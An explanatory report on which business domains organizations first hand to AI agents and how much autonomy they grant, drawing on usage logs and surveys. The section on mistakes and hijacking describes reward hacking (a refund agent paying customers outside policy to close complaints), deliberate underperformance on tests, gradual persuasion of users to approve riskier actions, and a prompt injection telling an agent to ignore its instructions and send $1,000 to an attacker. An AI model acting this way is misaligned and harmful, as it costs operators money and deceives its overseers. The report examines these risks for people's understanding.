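# Which Tasks Organizations First Hand to Autonomous AI Agents, and Why

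## What it means to hand a task to an AI agent

An AI agent is a computer system that connects an AI model to tools, so that the model's output can change something outside the conversation, such as by editing a file, updating a customer's record, sending an email or moving money. Organizations began to use agents in earnest in the mid-2020s, sooner for some tasks than others. Software teams let agents rewrite code while most finance and personnel departments still wanted a person to approve payments and hiring decisions. "Giving a task to AI" can mean asking a chatbot for advice or letting a program spend money unsupervised, so describing this order requires precise terms.

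### A model in a loop

Developers build most current agents around a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to generate text. A model by itself only returns text. To turn it into an agent, a developer gives the model a description of each tool and writes ordinary software that runs whichever tool the model's output specifies.

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop that her kettle arrived cracked and she wants her $60 back. The software gives the model her message, the shop's refund policy and a list of tools for finding orders, issuing refunds, sending email and passing the case to a member of staff. The model responds with a request to search for her order. The software runs the search and adds the order number and delivery date to the model's input. The model then picks another tool, and the cycle repeats. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* describes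 a version in which the cycle ends when the model replies without calling a tool or the run reaches a limit, such as a maximum number of turns.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of usage logs by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines agents by their tools. It also cites a shorter definition from the programmer Simon Willison, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Each use of a tool is a tool call, and researchers measure agent activity in usage logs by counting these calls.

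Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents, which choose their own next step, from workflows, in which developers fix the sequence in code and the model only fills in certain steps. A workflow could handle the cracked kettle by looking up the order, checking the date and paying the customer. It would struggle if she added that the kettle was a replacement for an earlier one and that the shop had charged her for both.

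Vendors and buyers apply the word "agent" more loosely than this. In *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026) propose six tests for whether a job needs an agent and apply them to two illustrative cases. A system to coordinate hospital discharges passes because nobody can specify the steps in advance and the work spans patient records, pharmacies and insurers. A code review bot, which some practitioners would call an agent, fails because its rules are explicit, it only reads code, and an agent would add little to a simpler set-up.

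### Autonomy is a permission

Autonomy here means how far an organization permits an agent to act without a person's approval. An agent may be able to complete a refund without being allowed to do so. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision and illustrates this by following one research request through five arrangements with the same model, tools and computer. In the most restrictive, the user plans the work and calls on the agent for help. In the loosest, the user can only watch and press an emergency off-switch.

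Real deployments show the same difference between capability and permission. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents at the oil company ExxonMobil, which rates what an agent can do and what it may do on separate five-level scales. One agent finds and repairs gaps in drilling-sensor data. The company rates its capability at level four but permits it only level three, so a supervisor must approve consequential repairs, because re-running a data load without oversight can corrupt the systems that depend on the data. The other agent helps oilfield engineers interpret reports. It could carry out multi-step tasks under supervision, but the company lets it only advise. Staff work under similar rules, since even a competent employee may need someone else's signature.

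Handing a task to an agent takes more than technical ability and legal permission. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for deploying agents, requires that the task be technically supported, that law, contract and company policy permit it, and that someone accountable decide to accept the remaining risk. Each requirement must be established separately. OpenAI makes a similar separation in its coding agent, Codex, where one setting limits what the agent can technically reach and another governs when it must ask for approval.

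An agent's permissions limit how much autonomy it can exercise, but an agent that stops to ask its user questions exercises less than it is allowed. For this reason, Anthropic treats autonomy as a joint product of the model, the user and the software when it measures how independently agents work in practice.

### One refund, four grades of permission

Published scales differ in how many levels they have and where they draw the lines. Four grades are enough to follow the kettle.

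With look-up-only access, the agent may read and report but not change anything. It finds the order, confirms that the kettle arrived nine days ago, checks that the policy allows refunds within thirty days, and reports this to a clerk. The clerk then sends the $60 refund through the payment system.

When each action needs approval, the agent fills in the refund and stops. The clerk sees the amount and the account, and approves or rejects the refund before any money moves. The email to the customer needs a separate approval.

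Under approval of listed actions, the shop decides in advance which actions need a person's approval, and the agent takes the rest on its own. If the list covers refunds above $100, the agent refunds the kettle immediately, but it would need the clerk's approval to refund a $900 espresso machine. OpenAI recommends roughly this kind of list. Its examples of actions that need human oversight until the agent has proved reliable include cancelling orders, issuing large refunds and making payments.

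When review comes afterwards, the agent refunds both the kettle and the espresso machine, and a supervisor reads some of the week's cases on Friday. She can tighten the policy or ask for money back, but the payments have already been made.

A human is in the loop when a person approves an agent's action, or can stop it, before it takes effect. An organization can guarantee this for everything the agent does by requiring approval of every action, or for only some actions by listing those that need approval.

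A single agent usually has different grades of autonomy for different actions. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends setting permission for each class of action, because the same agent does both trivial and consequential things. The agents in *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a platform for scientific computing, read logs and edit files in the user's project folders without asking, but always ask before they submit a computing job. Some actions should not be delegated at any grade. The hospital agent that Arora and colleagues sketch may read charts on its own and draft discharge instructions for a clinician's approval, but may never sign a discharge order. Customers therefore learn very little from a shop that advertises an "autonomous" refund agent unless the shop also says which actions the agent may take on its own, and up to what amount.

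### The older scale behind the grades

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces today's agent levels back to a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea vehicles. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) refined the scale in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. At level 1 the computer offers no help. It offers a full set of options at level 2, a short list at level 3, and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the action. From level 7 it acts first. It always informs the person afterward at level 7, only when asked at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it acts without regard to the person.

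The 2000 model also applies the scale separately to four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The shop could automate the first two almost completely and still leave the choice to a clerk. Parasuraman and colleagues stress that automation changes human work as well as replacing it. In this case, the clerk would judge an agent's proposals instead of the complaints themselves.

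The four grades line up roughly with the old scale and with the settings that Anthropic documents for Claude Code, its coding agent.

| Grade | Nearest level on the ten-level scale | Nearest Claude Code setting |
|---|---|---|
| Look-up only | 2 to 4 | Plan: explores and writes a plan, leaves the source code alone |
| Approval of each action | 5 | Manual: asks before most edits, commands and network use |
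| Approval of listed actions | 5 for listed actions, 7 or above for the rest | Accept edits: changes files in the working folder freely, asks about most other commands |
| Review afterwards | 7 to 9 | Bypass permissions: skips nearly all prompts |

Claude Code's auto mode, now the usual starting mode for interactive sessions, does not fit the table well. A second model checks actions before they run and blocks those that go beyond the user's request. No person approves routine actions, so they fall under review afterwards, but the older scale does not include this automatic check.

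### What surveys count, and what "first" means

A clerk who pastes the kettle complaint into a chatbot and copies out the reply is using AI, but not an agent. If an agent prepares the refund for her to approve, the shop is using an agent, but the agent acts alone only if the payment goes out without anyone reviewing it. In all three cases, the shop would answer yes to a survey question about whether it "uses AI in customer service," so the answers would not distinguish them. Asking about "agents" only partly solves this problem. One scale that *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reviews reserves the word for fully autonomous AI, which excludes most agents.

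Using an agent is very different from letting it act alone. Anthropic found signs of a human in the loop in 73% of 998,481 sampled tool calls by its customers' agents. The company treats that figure as an upper limit because its classifier sometimes detected a human when there was none, although some human review may also have gone undetected.

"First" is also ambiguous. The first domain to receive agents could be the earliest, the largest by volume, or the one where agents have the most autonomy, and these may be different domains. Software engineering has the largest share of tool calls in Anthropic's sample, at nearly half. But groups of calls that deployed bug fixes to live web applications averaged only 4.8 on a ten-point scale of how independently agents seemed to work, compared with 7.6 for sending meeting reminders and 7.7 for trading cryptocurrency.

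Both measures are flawed. Counting tool calls gives more weight to work with many small steps, such as repeated file edits, than to a refund that takes four. The autonomy scores are a model's estimates of how agents behaved and don't record what they were permitted to do, and Anthropic could not tell whether anyone executed the trades. Still, software could have come first by volume but not by autonomy, so anyone making a claim about the order needs to specify which they mean.

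### Features of the task

The order in which organizations hand over tasks presumably depends partly on the tasks themselves. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, lists eleven features that bear on how to delegate a task. They include the task's complexity, duration, cost, required resources, and how uncertain its inputs and outcome are. Others are criticality (how severe a failure would be), constraints (legal, ethical or operational limits on how to do the job), contextuality (how much background, often sensitive, the agent must have), and subjectivity (how far success depends on taste).

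The remaining two are verifiability and reversibility. Verifiability is how easily, quickly and reliably someone can tell whether the work is right. Tomašev and colleagues rate mathematical proofs, which a program can check, as highly verifiable and open-ended research as hard to verify. Reversibility is how easily, quickly and completely someone can undo the effects. They count drafting an email as reversible, but not sending it to an outsider, deleting a database or executing a financial trade.

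Even a small task like the kettle refund can be easy to check or undo in some parts and hard in others. The shop can confirm the purchase in seconds, but it has at most a photograph to show whether the kettle arrived cracked. It can cancel a draft refund at no cost, but once the money is sent, the shop has to ask the customer to give it back.

Four forces might explain which tasks organizations hand over first: the cost of the work with and without an agent, how easy the work is to check, how easy it is to undo, and liability, the legal duty to answer for harm and pay for it. The first three closely correspond to some of the eleven features. Liability depends as much on law and contracts as on the task, so the same action can carry a different legal risk in another country or industry.

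### Mistakes, hijacking and misaligned behaviour

The level of permission also determines how much damage a wrong action can do before anyone notices. An agent can issue a refund it shouldn't have for different reasons, and these errors can look identical in the shop's accounts.

The agent may have made a mistake while trying to do the task the shop had set. The customer bought two kettles, and the agent matched her complaint to the more expensive one and paid her too much.

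An AI agent may be pursuing an outsider's goal because the outsider has hijacked it. OpenAI gives the example of a message that tells the agent to ignore its previous instructions and send $1,000 to the attacker's account. A language model receives both its instructions and customers' messages as text, so it can mistake a message for an instruction.

Misaligned behaviour occurs when an agent pursues something its operator did not intend, with no outsider involved. Suppose developers trained the refund agent to increase the share of complaints it closes without help from staff. The agent then refunds even customers it has correctly identified as falling outside the policy, because paying them closes their complaints. This is called reward hacking, which means satisfying the measure of success without doing the intended task. The measure is realistic, since several companies selling support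 agents, according to Anthropic, charge only for successful resolutions.

The payment record alone will rarely show which of these cases occurred. An investigator would also need to know what information the agent had, whose instruction it followed, and whether its errors tend to raise its score. The remedy depends on the case too, because a more capable model should confuse fewer orders but may exploit a badly chosen score more thoroughly.

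Misalignment could in principle cause worse problems than a bad score. Tomašev and colleagues judge that most current agents arguably have no hidden goals that they would pursue against their users' instructions, but cite controlled experiments in which models deliberately underperformed on tests. Feng and colleagues suggest that a misaligned agent might gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve riskier actions. This could happen even if a clerk had to approve every refund.

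## The order in which domains received agents

The evidence on which domains received agents first comes from snapshots, because nobody has published a record of when each department in a large sample of organizations got its first agent. AI companies have counted what their customers' agents did over a few weeks or months, and survey teams have asked organizations where they use agents, or AI in general. Depending on the snapshot, the leading domain is software engineering, IT, office administration, or sales and marketing. These results conflict less than they appear to, because the sources count different things.

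### Two logs from one company

The clearest evidence for software comes from the autonomy study that Anthropic published in February 2026. The study randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, which outside developers use to build Claude into their own products. The calls came from thousands of customers in late 2025 and early 2026. Claude classified the calls because privacy limits kept staff from inspecting the data by hand.

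Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls, while business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each made up a few percent at most. SaaStr, a business software blog, reports 4.3% for sales, 4.0% for finance and 0.9% for legal work.

A few months later, people were using another Anthropic product, Claude Cowork, for very different work. Cowork, launched in January 2026, is an agent for people who don't program, who use it through a chat window instead of a programmer's terminal. Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026) sampled 1.2 million sessions from more than 600,000 organizations between May 11 and 31 and used an automated classifier to sort them into 20 kinds of work. "Business process and operations", such as combining scattered updates into one report or reconciling spreadsheets, made up 33.4% of sessions. Content creation and copywriting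 followed at 16.4%. Software development came third at 8.7%, ahead of running software infrastructure (7%), research (6.4%) and data analysis (5.8%). Legal and compliance work made up 1.3% and customer support 0.8%.

Part of this comes from the classification, which has no separate categories for marketing, finance or human resources, so much of that work is counted under business process and operations. Software's small share is also misleading, since developers who want an agent to write code mostly use Claude Code. Still, once people outside software had a general-purpose agent in Cowork, they used it mainly for the paperwork that comes with almost every job.

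The newest edition of the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, sorts conversations by what they produce. In chat and Cowork combined, about a sixth of conversations produced code and other technical work, about a third produced written deliverables such as documents and presentations, and about a third produced explanations and advice. In conversations for work, the most common product was a document or report (20%), compared with 7% for email drafts. These figures are only loose evidence about agents, because they include ordinary chats, and about 35% of weekday conversations were personal.

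The same edition has better evidence on autonomy because it compares similar work across products. Anthropic rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average than chat and Cowork conversations, and about two-thirds of that gap came from people delegating the same tasks more fully. When people wrote a blog post or article, the median chat or Cowork conversation took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session contained one human prompt. The autonomy gap shrank but persisted when Anthropic compared sessions that used the same model. A domain's place in the order may therefore depend on which product its workers use, or on who chooses that product, as well as on the work itself.

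### Where organizations say they are scaling agents

Surveys can cover organizations that use any vendor's models. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey of 1,719 people at all levels of organizations, conducted in May and June. McKinsey asked whether their organizations had taken agents past experiments and pilots into a "scaling" phase. It defined agents as systems that act in the real world and can plan and carry out several steps on their own. Respondents answered the question about a business function only if their organization regularly used AI in that function, but the reported percentages are shares of the whole sample.

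IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, a trade-press summary, adds that the respondents came from 97 countries and that McKinsey weighted their answers by each country's share of global GDP. It lists IT first at 12%, followed by knowledge management (finding and organizing what a company knows) at 11% and software engineering at 10%. Service operations and product development were each at 9%, marketing and sales at 8%, and human resources at 7%. Three functions tied at 5%: risk, legal and compliance; strategy and corporate finance; and supply chain management. Manufacturing was last at 3%.

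The differences among the top domains are too small to support a ranking. Even in a random sample of this size, a figure near 10% would have a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points either way, and McKinsey's sample was not random. The gap between IT at 12% and legal work at 5% is much harder to attribute to chance.

Rates also differ widely between industries. At technology companies, 31% of respondents reported scaling agents in software engineering, compared with 16% in media and telecommunications and 10% at financial institutions. Technology companies supplied 208 of the 1,719 respondents. By a rough calculation that ignores McKinsey's weighting, excluding them lowers the overall figure for software engineering to about 7%, but the figure for IT only to between 10% and 11%. Software engineering may therefore not be ahead outside the technology industry.

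Other industries started with their own core work. Tinkoff and colleagues found that consumer goods companies and retailers most often use agents in marketing and sales, while advanced manufacturers use them in supply chains and production. Manufacturing's 3% is low partly because the total includes organizations without factories, such as banks and consultancies.

Software stood out much more when McKinsey asked in the same survey about types of tools instead of departments. About two in ten respondents said their organization was scaling software coding agents, and a similar share said so of all other AI agents combined. The departmental figure of 10% probably understates how many organizations have agents writing code, because some respondents may not think of a coding tool as an agent "in software engineering", and employees in other departments use coding agents too.

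McKinsey asked a similar question a year earlier, and the comparison complicates the idea that software came first. McKinsey's *Agentic AI advances* charts the answers of 1,993 participants from the summer of 2025. Software engineering is sixth of eleven functions in that chart, which appears to run from most to least common, behind functions including marketing and sales, service operations and product development. By 2026 it had risen to third. Among technology companies, the share scaling agents in software engineering grew from 24% to 31% over the same year, while the share in IT barely moved, from 22% to 23%. Software engineering may have led in how intensively people used agents while still catching up in how many organizations had scaled them.

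### What builders report

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) surveyed people who build agents. Between July and October 2025 they collected 306 responses through a conference, a meetup, an online course and professional networks, and kept the 86 that described systems in pilot or production. Of these, 69 named a domain, and a system could count under more than one. Technology accounted for 48%, finance and banking for 44%, and corporate services for 42%.

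Those shares amount to roughly 33, 30 and 29 systems out of 69, so a few different respondents could have reversed the order. Pan and colleagues caution against reading their results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The survey does show that builders had put agents to work in 26 domains by late 2025, well beyond software.

It is less clear what those agents were doing, because "finance" or "healthcare" describes the customer's industry and not the task. Pan and colleagues also interviewed 20 teams, whose examples are more specific. One team's agents prepare requests for insurance approval on behalf of clinicians. A survey could count that system as healthcare, although it doesn't decide on treatment. Another team's agents help sales staff with customer care, and a third's help software engineers sort incoming incidents.

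Teams also said in interviews that they released agents to their own employees before customers, because mistakes inside the company did less damage and people were on hand to catch them. Among the surveyed systems, 52% mainly served employees and 40% customers. Within customer service, an agent that helps a support clerk find an answer would therefore tend to arrive before one that replies to the customer directly.

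### Surveys of AI in general

Government statistics cover far more organizations but measure AI use more broadly. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) uses questions on AI that the US Census Bureau added to its regular business survey from November 2025 to February 2026. The Bureau contacted about 1.2 million businesses, and about 117,000 responded (around 10%). About 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function.

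Among those adopters, 52% used AI in sales and marketing, 45% in strategy and business development, and 41% in IT. Distribution, production and sourcing were the functions least likely to use it. The questions covered AI of any kind, so these figures don't show that agents reached sales before software. The most common task for generative AI was writing or editing, at 85%, followed by searching for information or technical help, at 50%. A shop owner who asks a chatbot to polish a newsletter, for example, is using AI in marketing without using an agent.

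The Census figures also count every firm equally, regardless of size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that the share of firms using AI rises from 18% to 32% when firms are weighted by employment. Many small businesses make sales but have no software team, so counting firms equally would push sales up the list and IT down.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) surveyed 352 financial firms between October 2025 and January 2026: 203 fintechs (younger companies built around technology) and 149 traditional institutions. The firms volunteered and assessed themselves. Software development was the most mature use, with 42% of firms reporting full deployment and another 33% a pilot or system in development. Process automation was slightly more widespread, at 79% across both stages, but only 32% of firms reported full deployment.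 For customer support, 27% reported full deployment and 46% a pilot. For human resources, the figures were 11% and 34%.

These figures also cover AI of every kind, not only agents. For example, 29% of firms had fully deployed AI for fraud detection, more than for customer support. But banks commonly detect fraud with classical machine learning, which uses statistical models that learn from labelled past cases and return a score. These models do not take a series of actions through tools, as agents do. The Centre also found that 52% of the firms were at least piloting agents, but it did not link those agents to particular uses.

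The survey's best evidence on sequence is its comparison of firms that were scaling AI or had gone further with firms that were still exploring or piloting it. Among the less advanced firms, 69% used AI for software development, 61% for managing data and knowledge, and 36% for human resources. Among the advanced firms, the shares were 94%, 86% and 71%. Human resources showed the widest gap of any use. If less advanced firms tend to follow the same path as the advanced ones, software comes early and human resources late. However, the survey compares different firms at one moment, and the advanced group may simply contain more fintechs.

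### Why the sources disagree

A domain can look dominant or marginal depending on the unit of measurement. The table compares Anthropic's two logs with McKinsey's survey for domains that roughly match.

| Domain | Share of API tool calls | Share of Cowork sessions | Respondents scaling agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | Nearly 50% | 8.7% | 10% |
| Sales | 4.3% | 4.0% | 8%, with marketing |
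| Customer service | A few percent at most | 0.8% | 9%, as service operations |
| Finance | 4.0% | No separate category | 5%, with strategy |
| Legal | 0.9% | 1.3% | 5%, with risk and compliance |

Tool-call counts can heavily overrepresent work with many small steps. Suppose a shop's agents handle 1,000 refunds at four calls each and 100 software repairs at 60 calls each. The repairs account for 6,000 of the 10,000 calls, or 60%, but only 9% of the jobs.

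The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's figure. If software engineering produces half of all calls, and the average software job takes *m* times as many calls as the average job elsewhere, then software's share of jobs is 1/(1 + *m*). That is about 17% if software jobs take five times as many calls, and about 9% if they take ten times as many. Anthropic cannot calculate the actual share because it has no reliable way to group its API customers' calls into sessions. The share of calls is still the more useful figure for someone who wants to know where agents take the most actions, and so have the most opportunities to do something wrong.

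Surveys have the opposite bias. In McKinsey's results, a respondent whose company has hundreds of engineers running coding agents all day counts the same as one whose company has a single agent answering questions about parental leave. This understates the differences between domains. Agent use in a domain can also grow enormously within companies that already use them there without changing the domain's percentage.

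A single vendor's logs cover only that vendor's customers. In a survey linked to the Economic Index, Anthropic found that about 30% of respondents worked in computing and mathematical occupations, roughly matching those occupations' share of Claude use. These occupations make up only 4% of US employment. Some of the difference must reflect real demand, since programmers use AI heavily, but some may reflect Claude's particular popularity with programmers. Companies that build agents on other models could show a different mix.

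Even within one vendor, work moves between products. PPC Land reports that coding continued to shift from Anthropic's chat website to its API between November 2025 and February 2026, as Claude Code grew. Anyone looking only at the website would have concluded that people were handing over less code. The mix of tasks also depends on who has an account. TechInformed describes an analysis of ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's chatbot for businesses, across 973 organizations, in which engineers used it for technical work and debugging while finance staff used it for financial and tax tasks.

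The sources are also somewhat hard to compare because they span roughly a year in which agents spread quickly. Tinkoff and colleagues found that, among respondents from companies with at least $1 billion in revenue, the share scaling agents in at least one function rose from 27% in 2025 to 40% in 2026. Among those from smaller companies, it stayed at 22%. A survey dominated by large companies would therefore show agents in more places than one conducted a few months earlier among small firms.

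### A rough order in four bands

The evidence supports a rough grouping of domains but not a precise ranking. Besides date, volume and autonomy, "first" can refer to breadth, which the surveys measure as the share of organizations that have scaled agents in a domain. Using breadth as an imperfect substitute for date assumes that a domain where more organizations have scaled agents has probably been open to them for longer.

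| Band | Domains | Sense in which it holds this place | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and IT | Software engineering, IT support, infrastructure | Volume; probably also date | Firm on volume, moderate on date |
| Internal information work | Reports, spreadsheets, research, company knowledge | Breadth | Moderate; close to code and IT |
| Customer-facing work | Customer service, sales, marketing | Breadth and depth of deployment | Weak to moderate |
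| Consequential decisions | Payments, hiring, legal and clinical decisions | Autonomy | Plausible, with little direct measurement |

Code and IT lead by volume in Anthropic's API logs, and the margin is wide enough that reclassifying some calls would not change the result, but the logs cover only one vendor. It is less certain that code and IT were also the earliest domains to receive agents. Anthropic states that software engineers were the first to build and use agents at scale, and the Cambridge comparison is consistent with that. McKinsey's 2025 chart is the main evidence against it. IT is included mostly because it ranked first in McKinsey's survey, since the usage logs contain little about routine IT support. This evidence does not put code and IT first by autonomy, a measure on which meeting reminders scored well above deploying bug fixes to live applications.

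Internal information work is almost level with code and IT in breadth, and it leads by a wide margin in Cowork. It belongs in a separate band mainly because there is no sign that it generates a comparable volume of agent actions. The boundary between the two is also blurry, because employees can use coding agents for office work such as cleaning up a spreadsheet.

Customer-facing work is harder to place. By breadth, it is only two or three points behind knowledge management in McKinsey's results, and retailers put marketing and sales first. Other evidence suggests a later place. Some builders released agents to employees before customers, and among the financial firms in the Cambridge survey, pilots of AI for customer support outnumbered full deployments by 159 to 93. For software development, full deployments outnumbered pilots by 142 to 113. Within customer service, agents that look up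 answers for staff may have arrived well before agents that can issue refunds.

Placing payments, hiring, and legal and clinical decisions in this order requires separating them from the other work of their departments. Human resources, where 7% of organizations are scaling agents, is close to marketing and sales (8%) and ahead of manufacturing. But an agent in human resources might only schedule interviews and summarize the interviewers' feedback, two uses that Anthropic suggests for hiring managers. Anthropic also suggests that lawyers use Cowork to format and file documents. The departmental figures are therefore an upper limit on the share of organizations scaling agents for the decisions themselves, and the true share may be far lower.

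There is little direct evidence about those decisions. In Anthropic's API sample, tool calls that retrieved patients' medical records scored 3.2 out of 10 for autonomy, while automated checks on whether computer systems were running properly scored 8.0. However, retrieving a record is not a clinical decision. The cryptocurrency trades scored almost as high as those checks. If the trades were real, they would be an exception to the pattern of payments coming late in the order, though a trader who risks his own money is in a different position from a company paying its suppliers.

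Factories and warehouses are hard to place in any band. Production and distribution are near the bottom of both the McKinsey and the Census results, but this may reflect agents' limits more than organizations' unwillingness to let them do the work, since an agent that works through software can do only part of a physical job.

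## How much freedom agents get, and how it changes

An organization can use agents in every department without letting any of them act alone. There is less evidence on how much freedom agents get than on where they work, because that freedom depends on settings, company policies and habits that outsiders rarely see. Researchers have mostly inferred it from usage logs or asked people about it.

### Safeguards in the logs

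Anthropic estimates that 80% of its API customers' tool calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval, and that 73% had a human in the loop. Anthropic cannot see every safeguard that customers build into their own software, so some of the remaining 20% may also have come from agents with safeguards.

Humans were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of calls on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests two reasons. Approving each step becomes impractical when a job has hundreds of them, and complex jobs may come disproportionately from experienced users, who supervise less closely. A simple task can be more dangerous than a complex one, so these figures don't show that the most dangerous work gets the least supervision. For example,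 a one-line change to a payment system can do more harm than a badly written compiler that nobody uses yet.

### Ten steps at most

Pan and colleagues asked builders of deployed agents how many steps their systems take before a person intervenes. Of the 60 who answered, 68% reported at most ten steps, and 47% reported fewer than five. The 68% figure would have a margin of error of about 12 points even if the sample were random, which it was not. Research prototypes ran for many more steps than deployed systems, which suggests that teams tighten the limits when real users arrive.

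Two to five researchers interviewed each of 20 teams for 30 to 90 minutes, and at least three people then independently sorted the notes into themes. Sixteen of the teams had fixed the main sequence of work in advance. For example, the agent that prepares insurance requests for clinicians always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. It decides how to do each part but cannot change the order or the goal. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in an isolated test environment with automated checks on the results.

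Other teams limited what their agents could reach. One agent investigates software incidents and writes bug reports but cannot change the live system. Another has the same access rights as the employee using it. Releasing agents to employees before customers is a similar precaution. Teams mostly gave reliability as the reason for these limits, and it was also the challenge that builders most often ranked first.

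A cap on steps is a crude control, however, because whether a step moves money matters more than how many steps the agent takes. The kettle refund takes about four tool calls, so an agent could pay the wrong customer well within a ten-step limit.

### What companies and developers report

Executives at large companies describe even tighter limits. *Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026), from the payments news site PYMNTS, reports a May 2026 survey of 60 senior technology executives at US companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue. Every wholesaler, 90% of retailers and 85% of construction firms limited agents to looking things up. No company fully allowed agents to act autonomously. The percentages fit about 20 firms per industry, so the 5% of retailers that let agents act with a person's approval may be a single company.

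The wholesalers used AI for 35 of the 75 tasks in the survey, including drafting contracts and detecting security threats. They were also the group most likely to name semi-autonomous AI as a five-year goal.

By contrast, Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, reports on a much larger survey, in which the research firm Vanson Bourne questioned 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in revenue. For each of five kinds of AI, more than half said their teams' systems could act within set rules without routine review, or complete whole processes without human approval. The share was highest for chatbots and virtual agents, at 59%.

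The surveys conflict partly because of their wording. If a shop's agent pays refunds under $100 on its own, its executives could truthfully say both that they have a system that acts within set rules and that they don't "fully" allow autonomous action. The larger survey also covered older technology, such as robotic process automation, in which software repeats a scripted series of clicks and entries. Companies have always let such scripts run unattended, so their use is little evidence of how much freedom companies give agents.

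Wording cannot explain the whole gap, because agents with only look-up access cannot issue even small refunds. The rest may reflect a difference between policy and practice. PYMNTS surveyed technology executives, who know the official rules, while Vanson Bourne's respondents described what they believed their teams were running. In the larger survey, 31% reported that staff used unapproved tools. Among companies that had deployed AI quickly, 25% reported losing visibility or control, or losing track of agents' permissions. Both surveys also have a commercial context. Pogorelec's article quotes the chief executive of Avanade, a technology consultancy that helps companies adopt AI.

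Even software developers, who might be expected to give agents the most freedom because they use them so much, usually supervise them. *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports a late-April survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals by Stack Overflow, the question-and-answer site for programmers. The share using agents at work had risen to 59%, from 31% in the site's 2025 survey, and daily use had risen from 14% to 37%. Yet 63% still rarely or never let agents run entirely on their own, and 60% blocked agents from making system changes without approval. On the reasons for this caution, *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) reports that 82% worried about accuracy and 77% about security and privacy.

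Stack Overflow's respondents were not a random sample. People choose to take part in the annual survey, and frequent users of the site are more likely to see it, according to Our World in Data, which republishes some of the figures. The samples may also differ between the two years, so the growth figures are less certain than the finding that respondents are cautious about autonomy.

IT departments outside software companies also seem to want both autonomy and human oversight. According to The Agile Brand Guide's *New Riverbed Global Survey Finds Agentic AI is Reshaping IT* (2026), 90% of respondents planned to pursue IT systems that run themselves, while 77% required human approval. Riverbed, which sells IT monitoring tools, has an interest in both findings.

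### British finance, counted two ways

The best-known official figure on autonomy comes from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority that classified individual uses of AI rather than whole firms. The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk* reports that 2% of uses involved fully autonomous decisions. Some automated decision-making was present in 55% of uses, and about a quarter of those were semi-autonomous, meaning the AI made a range of decisions itself but people oversaw the critical or ambiguous ones. Most of the models did work of low importance to the firm.

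These numbers are out of date because they come from before most firms had agents, and they cover AI of every kind. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* still takes its adoption figure from the 2024 survey and notes that the two regulators are working on an update.

A more recent figure is very different. CIO Dive cites a June 2026 report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, in which 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those gave them autonomy. Two years of progress may explain some of the difference, but so does counting firms instead of uses. If 100 banks each had 50 uses of AI and let an agent act alone in one of them, all of the banks would give an agent autonomy, but only 2% of uses would be autonomous. Both figures would be correct, but only the second gives an idea of how much of the work happens without a person.

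### How users loosen their grip

Anthropic can track how individual Claude Code users change the permissions they grant over time, which a single snapshot cannot show. During the study period, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval for all actions in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had reached 750 sessions. The rise was gradual, which fits a slow build-up of trust better than a single decision to stop reviewing each action.

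Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work between the user's instruction and the moment the agent stops. Users who approve each command have little reason to interrupt, since they can refuse the next one. Once they let the agent run, they have to watch and step in. On the scale of four grades, the experienced users moved from approving each action towards reviewing work during or after the fact. Anthropic interprets the interruptions as a sign of active monitoring.

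That reading is tentative. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Much of this is steering, and it doesn't show that users would notice a harmful action among hundreds of harmless ones. The comparison also doesn't separate learning from selection. It covers people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published it in February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to delegate from the start.

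The agent also limits its own independence. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. 35% of its stops were to offer a choice between approaches, and 11% were to get approval or confirmation. Anthropic trains the model to ask such questions but cautions that the model may not ask them at the right moments.

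### From a person's approval to an automated check

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by mid-2026, 25% of interactive sessions began with all permission prompts switched off. Where prompts remained, users approved 97% of them, but they rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented.

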